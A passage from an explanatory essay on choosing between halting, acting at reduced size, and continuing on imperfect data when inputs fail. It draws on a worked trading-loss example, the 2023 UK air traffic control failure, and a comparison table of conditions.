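- A quarter-size order loses a quarter of $24,900, or $6,225, plus whatever harm remains from covering only part of the position.

If the quarter-size order prevents a quarter of the harm from halting, $15,000 of harm remains and the average loss is $21,225, which is worse than placing no order. A reduced order is never better than both a full order and no order when the harm prevented and the losses from trading are proportional to order size. But if the quarter-size order prevents half of the harm, the average loss is $16,225, and the quarter-size order is the best of the three options.

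Acting at a smaller size is worthwhile when the first part of an action provides most of the benefit. A small sale may raise enough cash to stop a broker from selling the whole position. In a market that has lost its buyers, even a modest offer to buy at a reasonable price would prevent trades at one cent. A smaller size also makes sense when losses rise faster than size, for example because a large order worsens its own price, or when the owner couldn't survive the full loss.

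Britain's air traffic controllers used this approach during the 2023 failure. They still had flight data for the next four hours, but it grew less accurate as aircraft changed speed and route. NERL limited traffic to 360 flights an hour at 11:00, 60 at 12:20 and 30 at 13:00, to match what staff could update by hand. It also exempted some urgent flights. Closing the airspace would have been no safer for aircraft already in the air, but without limits on traffic, controllers would have had data they couldn't trust.

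For a trading agent, the reduction has to be in units of the asset, like the unit limits that RTS 6 requires, because a smaller budget divided by a falsely low price can still produce an enormous order.

### Choosing a response

For the same action, some of the conditions below may favor halting and others acting. The first two usually matter most, because they determine whether H is small or large compared with L. The choice applies to each action separately, so a lender may refuse new loans, liquidate only the worst existing ones and accept repayments as usual.

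| Condition | Halt | Act at a reduced size | Continue on imperfect data |
|---|---|---|---|
| State during a halt | Safe for as long as necessary, like holding cash | Safe for a limited time, like a lender with spare collateral | None, like a rocket in flight |
| Cost of a wrong value | Far more than the cost of halting | Bearable at a small size, ruinous at full size | About the same as the cost of halting, like an expired web address |
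| Undoing a mistake | Impossible or very expensive | Possible for part of the action | Easy, or the next read corrects it |
| Extent of the fault | Unknown, or several items have failed | One item has failed and can wait in a quarantine | Only updates have failed, and the stored copy ages slowly |
| Other systems using the same data | Few, or all of them halt under one common rule | Many, and they would otherwise all withdraw | Many that can't work without this one |
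| Who gains from a halt | Nobody | Someone who would have to silence several sources | Someone who can silence the source cheaply, if acting can't be exploited as well |
| Time until someone can end the halt | Shorter than the safe period | Uncertain | Longer than the safe period |
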